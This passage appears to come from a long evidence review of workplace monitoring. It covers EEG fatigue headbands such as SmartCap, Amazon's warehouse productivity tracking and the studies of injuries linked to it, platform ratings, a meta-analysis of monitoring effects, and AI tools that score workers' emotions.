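The Chilean researchers tested SmartCap in their laboratory on 15 volunteers, of whom eight had slept for at least seven hours and seven for at most four. Each wore it with a medical-standard EEG for 20 minutes while watching a screen of 150 grey shapes and clicking whenever one turned green. The two recordings had the same overall structure. The researchers then examined data from mines in Chile and Australia, where higher fatigue levels were more common at night, as expected. The assessment was only partly independent, because a division of the Chilean mining company Codelco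 requested it, and EdanSafe supplied the mine data and a special version of the headband.

Neither result gives an error rate. For that, the Chilean report cites an earlier assessment at Monash University in Australia, which compared SmartCap with a test in which people must keep responding to a signal. The most serious lapses made up 6.25 per cent of the data. In these, the person missed four or more signals in a row, did not respond for at least 12 seconds and was almost certainly asleep.

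| | Lower alarm threshold | Higher alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses detected | 100% | 94.7% |
| Other periods wrongly flagged | 26.0% | 17.9% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 80% | 74% |

Roughly three out of four alarms were false, although the device caught nearly every lapse. The Chilean researchers caution that these figures don't apply directly to the product used in the field, which processes its readings differently. They also note that a "false" alarm may still be useful, because someone can be dangerously drowsy without having missed four signals. But false alarms would presumably make up a larger share on an ordinary shift, when drivers probably fall asleep much less than 6 per cent of the time. If only one period in 100 contained a serious lapse, about 5 per cent of the alarms at the higher threshold would be correct.

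This trade-off might be acceptable for a warning inside the cab. A false alarm briefly irritates the driver, while an accident could involve a loaded dump truck, which can weigh 500 tonnes. However, EU-OSHA warns that frequent false alarms may lead workers to ignore the warnings.

The evidence is also weaker for individuals. In the Chilean laboratory, SmartCap's fatigue level did not consistently change when the EEG showed signs that a person was drifting towards sleep. Two night-shift miners' fatigue levels rose and fell similarly over the shift, but the miners spent very different amounts of time at the higher levels. The researchers could not tell whether one of them was less fit to work or his brain activity merely looked different. Bongers's covering letter mentions the good signal and the day-and-night pattern, but not this finding.

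A few people set off most of the alarms. EU-OSHA reports that between 4 and 7 per cent of any workforce accounts for 75 per cent of "risk events". Some of these workers may have sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and would benefit from finding out. Others may have brain rhythms that the algorithm repeatedly misclassifies as fatigue. An employer could not tell the two groups apart from a list of names, though a sleep clinic could. Wenco's *Wearable technology for effective fatigue management* promotes the headband as a way to "identify risk-prone operators" so that employers can support them.

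EU-OSHA reports that the industry has a phrase for workers' fear of fatigue monitoring, "get tired and get fired", and that some workers resist wearing the device or wear it incorrectly. An Anglo American manager said SmartCap "is not a disciplinary system", but whether it is used for discipline depends on each employer, because Wenco's customers own the data. SmartCap's developer urges these customers to put their assurances to workers in writing.

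### Do the alerts prevent accidents?

Headband alarms should in principle improve safety, because they can wake a driver or make him stop. Wenco states that customers have seen safety improve "immediately after deployment". The most specific account, an EU-OSHA case study, describes an Australian mining operation that in 2012 made the headband compulsory for the drivers of its 83 haul trucks and sent the alarms to a central control room, which intervened when necessary. According to the study, the system cut "fatigue incidents" to almost zero.

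The case study is weak evidence. It describes no comparison group, and the mine already had a programme for managing fatigue. Supervisors in the control room had also started to intervene, which might have helped even if the brain signal was poor. "Fatigue incidents" need not be accidents, and the study doesn't explain how the mine counted them. If the count came from the headband's own alarms, it would fall whenever drivers found ways to avoid setting them off, whether or not they were safer.

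A good test would give the device to some crews months before others and compare their collisions, using enough trucks to detect a difference in such rare events. In *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies*, Bongers acknowledged to a conference on fatigue that validation studies in controlled settings were "rarely independent" and that no standard method existed for testing these products in the field.

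### Earbuds and headphones for the office

Emotiv, an American company, sells the MN8, a pair of earbuds with one EEG channel for each ear. *How EEG tech aids workplace wellness* (Nayak, 2022) presents it as a way to monitor stress and attention at work in real time, and mentions partnerships with the software company SAP and the property firm JLL. The MN8 was still on sale in 2026, when Emotiv's *Your Guide to the MN8 Price and Overall Value* listed it at $399 and recommended it mainly to developers and researchers. Emotiv's *EEG Headphones for Cognitive Wellness*, however, still promotes it for workplace wellness programmes.

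The product and its price are documented. The supplier says it measures attention and stress accurately, but neither Nayak's article nor the price guide gives an error rate to support this. The partnerships don't show that any manager has judged an employee by the readings. SAP's project with Emotiv was about personalised learning, and the JLL studies were about workspace design.

Independent researchers have used sensors around the ear to detect a change relevant to fatigue. In *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*, van Klaren, Maij and colleagues (2024) used a different ear-EEG device to record people at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre before and after a short night's sleep. After too little sleep and a day in the office, 12 participants had more alpha power. The study found this change across a small group after a known cause, so it does not show that the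 signal alone could reveal one person's attention.

The strongest results for wearable EEG come from sleep research. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review, finds that many devices agree moderately or substantially with the standard clinical method on a person's sleep stage, though results vary with the device, the number of channels and the algorithm. Sleep stages are easier to measure than focus at work because sleepers lie still and aren't chewing or doing tasks, and because experts agree on what the stages are but have no comparable definition of focus.

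EEG equipment is becoming less conspicuous. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes over-ear headphones from Neurable that hide 12 EEG sensors and give the wearer feedback on focus and fatigue. They are a consumer product, and people may well wear them at work to listen to music.

### The Chinese sensor caps

The best-known story about brain monitoring at work comes from China and rests on a single press report. In 2018, the South China Morning Post's *‘Forget the Facebook leak’* described caps and helmets with hidden sensors that detected "depression, anxiety or rage" in workers. Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, a manufacturer, told the newspaper it used the data to adjust the pace of production and the length of breaks. An official at State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power, which had about 40,000 employees, said the technology had raised profits by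 about 2 billion yuan since 2014 but refused to give details. A researcher at Ningbo University, the centre of the government-funded Neuro Cap project, said more than a dozen factories and businesses used its system. She said that when the system issued a warning, the manager would ask the worker to take a day off or move to a less critical post.

All of this comes from companies, officials and researchers with an interest in the technology. So does the figure of more than 90 per cent accuracy for caps worn by drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai railway, which came from the supplier's website. MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers’ privacy* said the caps probably didn't work, since the link between EEG and emotion is unclear, and called the profit claim "incredibly doubtful". Vice's *China Claims It’s Scanning Workers’ Brainwaves to Increase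 Efficiency and Profits* repeated the story and these doubts, so it doesn't count as a second source.

It is unclear whether any of these programmes is still running in 2026. A 2025 policy from seven Chinese government bodies, *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (translated by the American research centre CSET), calls for faster adoption of brain-computer products in manufacturing by 2027. The policy is evidence of what the government wants, but gives little indication of how many workers wear a sensor today.

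### Thoughts, and what a stored recording might reveal

None of these devices can read thoughts. A few electrodes on the skin pick up the combined activity of enormous numbers of cells, and software reduces it to a few scores, such as a fatigue index, that contain no words, opinions or plans. There is no good evidence that workplace headbands or earbuds could detect a specific intention, such as a plan to resign or join a union. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* (2024), a legal paper, suggests that neurotechnology could reveal employees' personal opinions or hidden irritation with their superiors, which goes well beyond the evidence for a device with two dry electrodes.

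Even a perfect attention score would not show what a worker was attending to. Sosa Navarro (2026), in *Workplace Neurosurveillance*, cites the legal scholar Allan McCay's warning about a "billable unit of attention", which law firms could use to charge clients for measured concentration instead of hours. A client might then be charged for a lawyer's concentration on a crossword.

The legal paper's other concern is better founded. Raw EEG may contain signs of epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease, and somebody could reanalyse an old recording with better methods years later, without the worker knowing. Two forehead channels would make a poor diagnostic test, but an employer could collect hundreds of hours of recordings from each person, far more than a clinic normally does. Nobody knows what future software might find in them, so workers who consent to the recording cannot know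 what they are agreeing to.

The risk depends heavily on whether anyone keeps the raw signal. According to EU-OSHA, SmartCap sends only a serial number and a fatigue level to the cloud, and the employer holds the list that links serial numbers to names. Sending so little data is a design choice, since the special version that EdanSafe lent to the Chilean researchers sent the raw EEG over Bluetooth. The MN8 comes with software for recording EEG because developers and researchers want the raw signal.

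The scores carry health information too, so discarding the raw signal would not remove the problem. EU-OSHA lists as a benefit that repeated fatigue alarms can lead a worker to discover sleep apnoea, but the employer may see those alarms first. Wenco's system also records location on public roads, including regular commutes. A manager who saw a year of a driver's fatigue levels, with times and places, might suspect a sleep disorder, a new baby or a second job.

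## What does constant measurement do to workers in warehouses, on platforms and in offices?

Most field evidence on monitored work concerns workers' output and behaviour, not their mental states. Records of output and behaviour are usually fairly accurate, so any harm comes mainly from how employers use them. The evidence is also relevant to newer tools that score mood or attention, because employers can use those scores in the same targets, rankings and warnings.

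### How a scanner leads to a warning

Amazon's warehouses have the best-documented system. Workers scan a barcode whenever they handle an item, and software uses the scan times to calculate several measures. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, describes them. "Rate" is the number of items a worker handles per hour, and "takt time" is the average number of seconds between scans. "Unknown idle time" builds up when a worker is logged in but inactive, or is logged out for at least 30 minutes in total without a reason that Amazon accepts. Once it passes an hour in a shift, Amazon also records "time off task".

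Targets vary with the building, the job and the season. Workers told the committee's staff of targets as high as 450 items an hour for picking goods out of storage and 600 an hour for sealing small packages with a machine. At 600 an hour, a packer repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift that includes an hour's break.

These averages leave little room for pauses. One worker had to keep his takt time at 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including any time he spent stretching, dealing with a faulty machine or going to the toilet. That is about 277 scans an hour. If he left his station for ten minutes, he would have to scan an item roughly every 11 seconds for the rest of the hour to catch up.

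Managers can follow all this during the shift. One messaged a packer on her screen that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked 8th out of 63. In at least several warehouses, junior managers must also talk to the slowest workers every day and complete a list of checks in software. One checklist includes whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen.

Slow workers risk formal warnings. Amazon told the committee that each week it compares people who do the same job in the same building, and that it may discipline the slowest 5 per cent. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, although the company says this is rare. In a team of 200 packers, ten people are in the slowest 5 per cent however hard the team works. If everybody speeds up by a tenth, the speed a worker needs to stay out of that group goes up by a tenth too. In 2020 Amazon warned these workers only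 if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, which would have spared many of the ten. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

Idle time can also lead to a warning. Amazon's records show that in December 2023 a worker built up 48 minutes of it in one morning and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager allowed 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Some workers learn of their recorded idle time only days or weeks later, when they may no longer remember what they were doing. One told the committee that she carried a notebook to record her own time, and another kept a timer running on his watch.

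In its published reply to the committee, Amazon says it bases its expectations on what each site's team is achieving, and that most people meet them. It has repeatedly denied having "fixed quotas". That may be literally true, since the targets change with the season and the team, but workers can still get a warning for missing them. On a tour of a Maryland warehouse, the committee's staff saw hourly rates for each job on a whiteboard.

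Some warehouse cameras, like scanners, collect data on workers' behaviour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes cameras over Amazon workstations that use AI to record where products go and what mistakes workers make. Human reviewers check some of the footage, and the system learns from their answers.

### Does the pace injure people?

Warehouse work is dangerous with or without software. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) reports that American warehouses recorded 5.5 injuries per 100 workers a year, about twice the average for all industries. Amazon reported 6.7 for 2022. The dispute is over whether Amazon's speed targets and warnings cause some of those injuries.

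Faster work means more repetitions, and repeated lifting, twisting and reaching can damage muscles, tendons and joints. Workers who are short of time may also skip precautions. Several told the Senate committee that they could not keep up if they used ladders properly or waited for a colleague to help with a heavy box.

The committee's staff heard from nearly 500 workers and interviewed 135 of them over 18 months. Amazon objects that this is a tiny fraction of its workforce and that many of the accounts are anonymous. A bigger problem than the sample's size is that the workers chose to come forward, and those with injuries had more reason to do so. Their accounts are good evidence of how the system can hurt someone, but not of how often it does.

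Official injury records cover far more people, but the committee and Amazon use different benchmarks to judge Amazon's record. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also calculated that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies. The second gap is larger partly because Amazon employs so many warehouse workers that its own injuries raise the industry average. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 staff. Neither comparison isolates the effect of monitoring, because Amazon also differs from its rivals in its robots, products and staff turnover.

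Early in the pandemic, injury rates in Amazon's warehouses fell by 40 per cent from their 2019 level. A team of Amazon researchers called Project Soteria tried to find out why, examining 42 possible factors with 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees. Amazon had stopped issuing warnings for slow work in March 2020 and had temporarily allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team concluded that both changes had helped. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team put down to stress and fear of dismissal. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent.

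Those results fit the idea that pressure causes injuries, but they don't prove it. The pandemic changed much else about warehouse work, including who came in and how many orders there were. People who received warnings may have been slow because they were already hurt. Unpaid leave might also reduce injury reports if people stay home with a sore back instead of reporting it.

The team asked to keep the pause on speed warnings. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". When the warnings returned in October 2020, the company applied them to the slowest 3 per cent, but it later went back to 5 per cent. The committee also found signs that the leaders had turned down a proposal to try new time-off rules at a few sites first. Such a trial would have given better evidence than the pandemic did, because Amazon could have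 compared those sites with similar ones that kept the old rules.

In 2022 a second internal team, Core AI, reanalysed Soteria's data and reached the opposite conclusion, that people who worked faster had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, a quality it called "frailty". Amazon relies on this analysis when it calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the work.

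Core AI's result has a serious weakness, which its report acknowledges. The team could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether people were slow before they got hurt or because they had got hurt. One man told the Senate committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour but could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Someone like him would make slow work look dangerous in Core AI's data. The team also lacked data on workers' targets, so it could compare fast workers with slow ones but could not test whether a higher target leads the same person to rush.

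Amazon also points out that its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. But the company attributes the faster deliveries to moving goods closer to customers and removing steps from the process. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast each person works, and the trend is weak evidence about the effect of pace. Amazon also points to a judge in Washington state who threw out the state's citations against it after six weeks of testimony, finding that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. The finding counts in Amazon's favour, but it does not establish that the pace is safe.

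Two smaller projects tested ways of reducing repetition. Between April and June 2021, pickers at one warehouse in Washington state spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Injuries to muscles and joints halved. Picking rates fell from 300 to 260 items an hour, then rose above 300. Another team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many repetitions a picker could do in a shift before the risk of a back injury rose. The committee says Amazon rejected the limit after testing its effect on customers, but Amazon says the project tested forced breaks and found them ineffective.

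On this evidence, pressure to work fast probably causes some of the injuries at Amazon, but nobody has shown how many. The effect of the monitoring is even harder to isolate, because a warehouse could set a punishing pace with a conveyor belt and no data on individuals. Scanner data let the company apply that pressure to each worker separately.

### What warehouse workers report

Gutelius and Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites in 42 US states between April and August 2023. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match the race and gender of Amazon's workforce. Forty-one per cent said they had been injured at Amazon, and 52 per cent felt burned out. In the previous month, 69 per cent had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion.

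The survey's injury figure is much higher than the 6.7 per 100 that Amazon reported, partly because the survey covered workers' whole time at the company and let them decide what counted as an injury. Amazon's figure covers one year and includes only injuries that needed more than first aid.

Among the 41 per cent of workers who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53 per cent had suffered an injury and 78 per cent felt burned out. Judging from the overall figures, each problem affected about a third of the other workers. These gaps are large, but the same people reported the pressure and the harm at the same time. A worker with a bad back may find an ordinary target oppressive, and an exhausted worker may remember more pressure than a colleague who feels well. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to click on the advertisement.

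Gutelius and Pinto also cite a study that used official injury records rather than workers' memories. It found that Amazon buildings with more robots had fewer traumatic injuries but more injuries of other kinds. Sprains and strains also rose in busy periods such as Prime Day, the company's annual sale. The researchers attributed the pattern to less varied tasks and a faster pace. This finding, too, concerns how work is organised, and monitoring is one part of that.

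*At Work and Under Watch*, Khan's 2024 report for the charity Oxfam, takes its Amazon figures from the same Illinois Chicago survey as *Pain Points*, so those figures do not independently support the earlier findings. It adds a survey of 444 Walmart warehouse workers and compares the results for both companies with an earlier survey of the whole industry.

| Share of workers reporting | Amazon | Walmart | Warehousing as a whole |
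|---|---|---|---|
| Technology measures their speed in detail, always or most of the time | 72% | 67% | 58% |
| Technology can tell whether they are actively engaged in work, always or most of the time | 77% | 62% | 47% |
| Their production rate makes it hard to use the bathroom, at least sometimes | 54% | 57% | not given |

In a warehouse, "actively engaged" usually means that the scanner is recording scans. This doesn't measure attention, because a worker could scan 300 items an hour while thinking about her holiday.

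Supply Chain 247's *The Harsh Reality for Amazon and Walmart Warehouse Workers* reports that about 40 per cent of the workers said monitoring added to the pressure to move faster even at the risk of injury. This is one of the few results that concern monitoring directly. Amazon complained of "flawed methodology and hyperbolic anecdotes" in a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. UNI Global Union, a union federation, commissioned a separate survey of more than 2,000 people in eight countries who said they worked for Amazon. TIME reported that 51 per cent of them thought the monitoring of their productivity had harmed their physical health. Both results rely on workers' own judgement of the cause.

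A year after Khan's report, Oxfam's *One Year Later* said the charity was still waiting for either company to act. By then several American states had passed laws on warehouse quotas, and France's data protection authority had fined Amazon over its use of scanner data.

### Ratings, pay and deactivation on platforms

Warehouse workers can at least argue with a supervisor, but drivers, couriers and online freelancers who find work through an app may never deal with one. The platform offers them jobs, calculates their pay, collects customer ratings and can deactivate their accounts, which amounts to dismissal for someone who depends on the app.

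Customer ratings are opinions, so a driver's average reflects traffic, prices and customers' prejudices as well as his driving. Suppose a platform averages a driver's last 100 ratings and deactivates anyone who falls below 4.6 out of 5. A driver with 90 five-star ratings and 10 one-star ratings has an average of exactly 4.6, so he could lose his account if one more five-star rating were replaced by a one-star rating. Some customers may mean four stars as a compliment because they think five should be rare, but a driver who received only fours would be deactivated.

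Pay can be just as hard to check. If an app replaces a fixed rate per mile with an offer that depends on many factors, a courier sees only the amount. A lower offer might reflect a shorter trip, weak demand or a change in the formula. She cannot tell which from her own jobs, though couriers who pool their records may be able to.

*It's Always a Losing Game* recounts how Calacci and Pentland worked with groups of workers for Shipt, an American grocery-delivery platform, to build a calculator that collected and compared wage data and revealed differences in pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers use a site called Turkopticon to rate the people who post jobs. Both tools give workers their own figures to compare with the platform's.

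The same paper draws on interview and forum research by Sannon and colleagues, who studied how gig workers cope with surveillance. Workers kept their own records as protection against unfair claims, swapped advice on Reddit, created false personas and used software to hide their location or identity. But a worker who breaks a platform's rules to protect herself can lose her account, and collecting evidence takes unpaid time.

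This research explains what workers do and why, but it does not show how many accounts platforms close unfairly or how insecurity affects workers' health. Platforms hold most of the data that could show how many closures are unfair. Some Uber drivers have gone to court in the Netherlands to get explanations of decisions about them.

### Monitoring across many kinds of job

Single studies of Amazon or Shipt might only reflect those companies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pooled 63 studies, with 70 separate samples of people, to estimate average effects. The studies compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, or asked workers how much they were monitored. Most took place in call centres or laboratories, so the results apply only loosely to modern office work.

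| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting resources | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no straight-line relationship. The confidence interval is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well. On average, monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and they performed no better.

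These correlations are small. If half of 200 employees were monitored and half of the 200 were stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 of the 100 monitored employees were stressed, compared with about 45 of the 100 others. Monitoring would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. Siegel and colleagues argue that a small effect could still do serious harm over years of daily monitoring. That is possible, but a correlation measured once cannot show whether the harm accumulates or people get used to being watched.

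The effects of monitoring can also vary widely between workplaces. If they follow a bell curve, the spread that Siegel and colleagues report implies that the true correlation with stress would lie between roughly −0.24 and 0.46 in about 95 per cent of settings, and the correlation with performance between about −0.21 and 0.19. An employer cannot assume that monitoring will make no difference just because the average is near zero. *The Invisible Eye*, a pair of field studies, found that more frequent electronic assessments were associated with better call quality. Siegel and colleagues mention another exception, an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a specific target to meet.

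#### Does monitoring cause the stress?

Experiments are the best way to learn what monitoring does to workers, because researchers decide at random who is monitored. The average correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in the 13 laboratory samples and 0.16 in the 21 field samples. Nearly all of the field studies compared workers who already had different amounts of monitoring, rather than assigning monitoring at random.

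One explanation is that employers monitor jobs that are already stressful, and that the monitoring itself does not cause the stress. Simple, repetitive tasks are the easiest to count, and they also give people little control over their work. On this view, removing monitoring software from a call centre would leave most of the stress in place.

The other explanation is that laboratory studies are too artificial to produce the effect. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another, participants made paper aeroplanes. Nobody in these studies feared losing a job or a bonus. Siegel and colleagues lean towards this explanation and think laboratory studies underestimate the harm. Field experiments could settle the question, but the team found only three.

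It is also unclear whether monitoring causes counterproductive behaviour. Workers may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate, but managers may also install more of it where people already misbehave.

#### Which kinds of monitoring are worse?

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly linked to low satisfaction when it came with performance targets (−0.25) than when it did not (−0.08). Feedback from the system made a bigger difference. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it. This is surprising because managers generally regard feedback as helpful. An agent may see from a running count of calls handled that she is behind, but not how to improve.

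However, only two samples with targets measured satisfaction, and only four with feedback measured stress. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, but only one of the four with feedback did, so the apparent effect of feedback could again be due to the difference between laboratories and real jobs.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that organisations which monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect more positive attitudes from staff. However, attitudes are not the same as health. An employer could explain a punishing target clearly and still exhaust the people who have to meet it.

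### How workers get round the system

Monitoring can fail to raise performance partly because workers respond to the measure instead of the goal. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people concentrated on the monitored parts of a task and neglected the rest. Some workers even produce false data. In older studies, call-centre workers left lines open after a customer had hung up, or pretended to be talking, so that the software would count them as busy.

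*It's Always a Losing Game* analysed a random 200 of 783 posts about workplace surveillance, written between 2019 and 2022 on nine Reddit forums about work, and included interviews with ten workers and managers. People responded to surveillance by complaining to one another, disguising what they were doing, deliberately working slowly or quitting. Many said that monitoring made them less productive, and some described managers who became more suspicious the more data they had.

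Of the 200 posts, 78 came from two forums with a political leaning, including one called "antiwork", and the researchers left out posts that drew few comments. The workers were therefore not typical, and the study cannot show how common resistance is. It does show how monitoring can make its own data unreliable. If a clerk keeps her mouse moving so that the software records her as active, her employer cannot tell from the record whether she is working.

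Even honest workers adapt to being measured. London bus drivers changed how they drove to avoid setting off a monitoring system or to beat their own previous scores, according to research that the paper reviews. This could make journeys safer if the system measures dangerous driving well, but thinking about a score could also distract drivers from the road.

Individual tactics rarely change the system and can get workers dismissed. They may also make the system harsher, since a manager who discovers a trick has a reason to buy software that detects it. The paper's researchers favour collective action and tools that workers help to design.

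### From behaviour to mental states

Some of this probably applies to software that estimates feelings or attention. Workers have at least as much reason to perform for an empathy score as for a call timer. An agent who learns that a bright tone raises her score can use one with every caller, including those who would prefer her to be brief. The score would then rise without any change in how she feels or how well she helps people. Decades of research on simpler measures found no average gain in performance, so employers also have little reason to assume that emotion scores will produce one.

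The evidence on warehouse injuries does not apply in the same way to AI that infers feelings. Warehouse targets can hurt people by making them lift and twist more often, which an empathy target does not do. The likely harms of an empathy target are psychological, such as the strain of keeping up a cheerful voice all day. A fatigue alarm might reduce injuries if it leads to a rest, but it could add to the pressure if it leads to a disciplinary warning.

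The correlation of 0.11 with stress also can't be used as an estimate for mood scoring, because half of the studies behind it date from 2009 or earlier, and they mostly concern calls, keystrokes and output. Scoring feelings is arguably more invasive, so it should make attitudes worse based on Ravid and colleagues' findings, but researchers still need to test that prediction.

More accurate emotion software would make fewer mistakes about what workers feel, but it would not stop an employer from punishing them for those feelings. Barcode scanners measure idle time far more reliably than any camera measures anger, yet a warehouse worker still received a written warning after explaining that he had been to the toilet.

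## What happens when employers score how workers feel?

Most of the evidence comes from call centres, because their software already scores agents for empathy and tone. In other workplaces, some tools that journalists describe as tracking feelings record only words or keystrokes, and others exist only in patents. Researchers have mostly asked workers what they expect emotion scoring to do and have seldom observed it in use.

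### What the tools measure

In a call centre, software can analyse the agent, the customer or both. Cogito analyses both, and a Hungarian bank ranked recorded calls by the emotion in them. Misreading the customer can also harm the agent. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes a hypothetical customer who rings her bank about a transaction she doesn't recognise. She may be afraid that someone has stolen her money, but because her voice is shaky and fast, the software labels her "frustrated", sends her to a queue for customers who might leave, and prompts the agent to calm her down. If the bank also scored the agent on the customer's mood, he could lose marks for following the prompt.

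Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, currently records behaviour rather than emotion. Durbin (2026) reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the company was testing it in 500 American restaurants. Patty answers questions about recipes and warns managers when a drink is running low. It can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Managers can ask for a friendliness score for a restaurant or a shift, according to Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile*. Because the score is based on set phrases, a bored cashier who says them could score higher than a warm one who greets a regular by name but doesn't use them.

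That would change if the software judged tone as well. Human Resources Director's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* reports that Burger King's chief digital officer told The Verge the company is "iterating" on ways to do this. The company says Patty is a coaching tool and is "not about scoring individuals". But if only one cashier serves the drive-through at night, the shift's score mostly reflects her work.

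Employers can also look for feelings in what staff write. Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells software for surveying employees and customers, argues in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that large language models can now find out how people feel about an issue, how strongly, and what they intend. Because he works for a supplier, his account is better evidence of what suppliers offer than of what employers do. He distinguishes "listening", which employers disclose and use to report only group results, from "monitoring", which is often secret and can lead to punishment. His example of listening is a company that tells staff it will search the chat from a quarterly webinar for common themes.

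Granger also advises employers to combine behavioural data, surveys and written comments if they want to predict who will perform well, make an extra effort or leave. This advice is hard to reconcile with his definition of listening. An employer can learn from the themes of a webinar that staff are angry about a new rota, but to predict which of them will leave, it has to connect messages to names.

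Chat is a much better source than a brain sensor for this purpose. When a worker messages a colleague that she has a job interview on Tuesday, the software only has to process the sentence, whereas inferring from a run of curt replies that she wants to leave is guesswork.

### Patents, and a lawsuit about something else

Patents show what companies have considered, which may be very different from what they use. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. Their patent applications cover ways to analyse voices, gestures and facial expressions, according to InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026). InternetUA also describes software already in use, from Visage Technologies, that checks truck drivers' faces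 for tiredness and lost concentration.

A Meta patent that attracted attention in July 2026 describes a wearable device that would record its owner's speech, transcribe it, and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing (MediaPost, *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads*, 2026). It would also analyse sighs and laughter, according to *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026). The MediaPost article mainly discusses what the device could mean for advertising. The patent does not show that Meta or any other employer plans to use the device on staff. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but does not require the owner to build it.

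Meta also faces a lawsuit, filed by employees in July 2026, over software that it allegedly used to choose people for layoffs. The reported allegations concern records of behaviour rather than emotion, although an October 2026 article in Human Resources Director discussed the case alongside reading emotion in chat.

The 26 anonymous plaintiffs were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta had said it would lay off, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). They claim that Meta chose people with the help of internal AI systems, keystroke and activity data, dashboards of how much each employee used AI, and performance rankings that algorithms helped to produce. *Human Resources Director* also lists screen content, messages and email among the data. Neither account mentions an allegation that Meta estimated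 what employees felt.

The plaintiffs had all taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. They argue that people cannot build up these scores while they are away, so rankings that ignore leave will place them towards the bottom. Suppose two programmers each earn 100 activity points for each month they work, but one takes four months of parental leave. She ends the year with 800 points and her colleague with 1,200, although they worked at the same pace.

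Meta says that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, without finding that Meta discriminated. If the plaintiffs are right about how the rankings worked, a score for enthusiasm in team chat could have the same flaw, because an employee on leave sends no messages.

### What workers say

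About 70 per cent of respondents to a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, opposed emotion recognition at work, InternetUA reports. Pew asked about AI that analyses employees' facial expressions, so people might answer differently about AI that analyses their voice or text.

People's views of monitoring seem to depend on the kind of data collected. In *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions*, Constantinides and Quercia (2022) asked 131 American online workers to judge 16 ways of tracking productivity, each in an office and in remote work. Participants rated how intrusive, harmful and hard to adopt each method was, and chose moral terms such as "unjust" or "caring" to describe it. They tended to see tracking facial expressions and physical movements as morally wrong, and were more accepting of tracking completed tasks, work emails and conversations in meetings.

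The scenarios were all hypothetical and concerned productivity, so they don't show that people would accept software that searches the same emails for resentment. Over half of the participants were managers, who may be more comfortable with monitoring than the people they manage.

In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults about the benefits and risks they saw in being subject to emotion AI at work. Some participants thought it might improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but the risks participants described outweighed the benefits. They worried about their health, their jobs and stigma, and some expected to hide their feelings or quit. These are expectations, and the study did not measure any change after an employer introduced such a system.

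For a smaller and more detailed study, *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw emotion recognition as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers propose a right to "emotional privacy", covering both people's emotions and information about them. Interviews can uncover reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but 15 are too few to show how many workers share those reasons.

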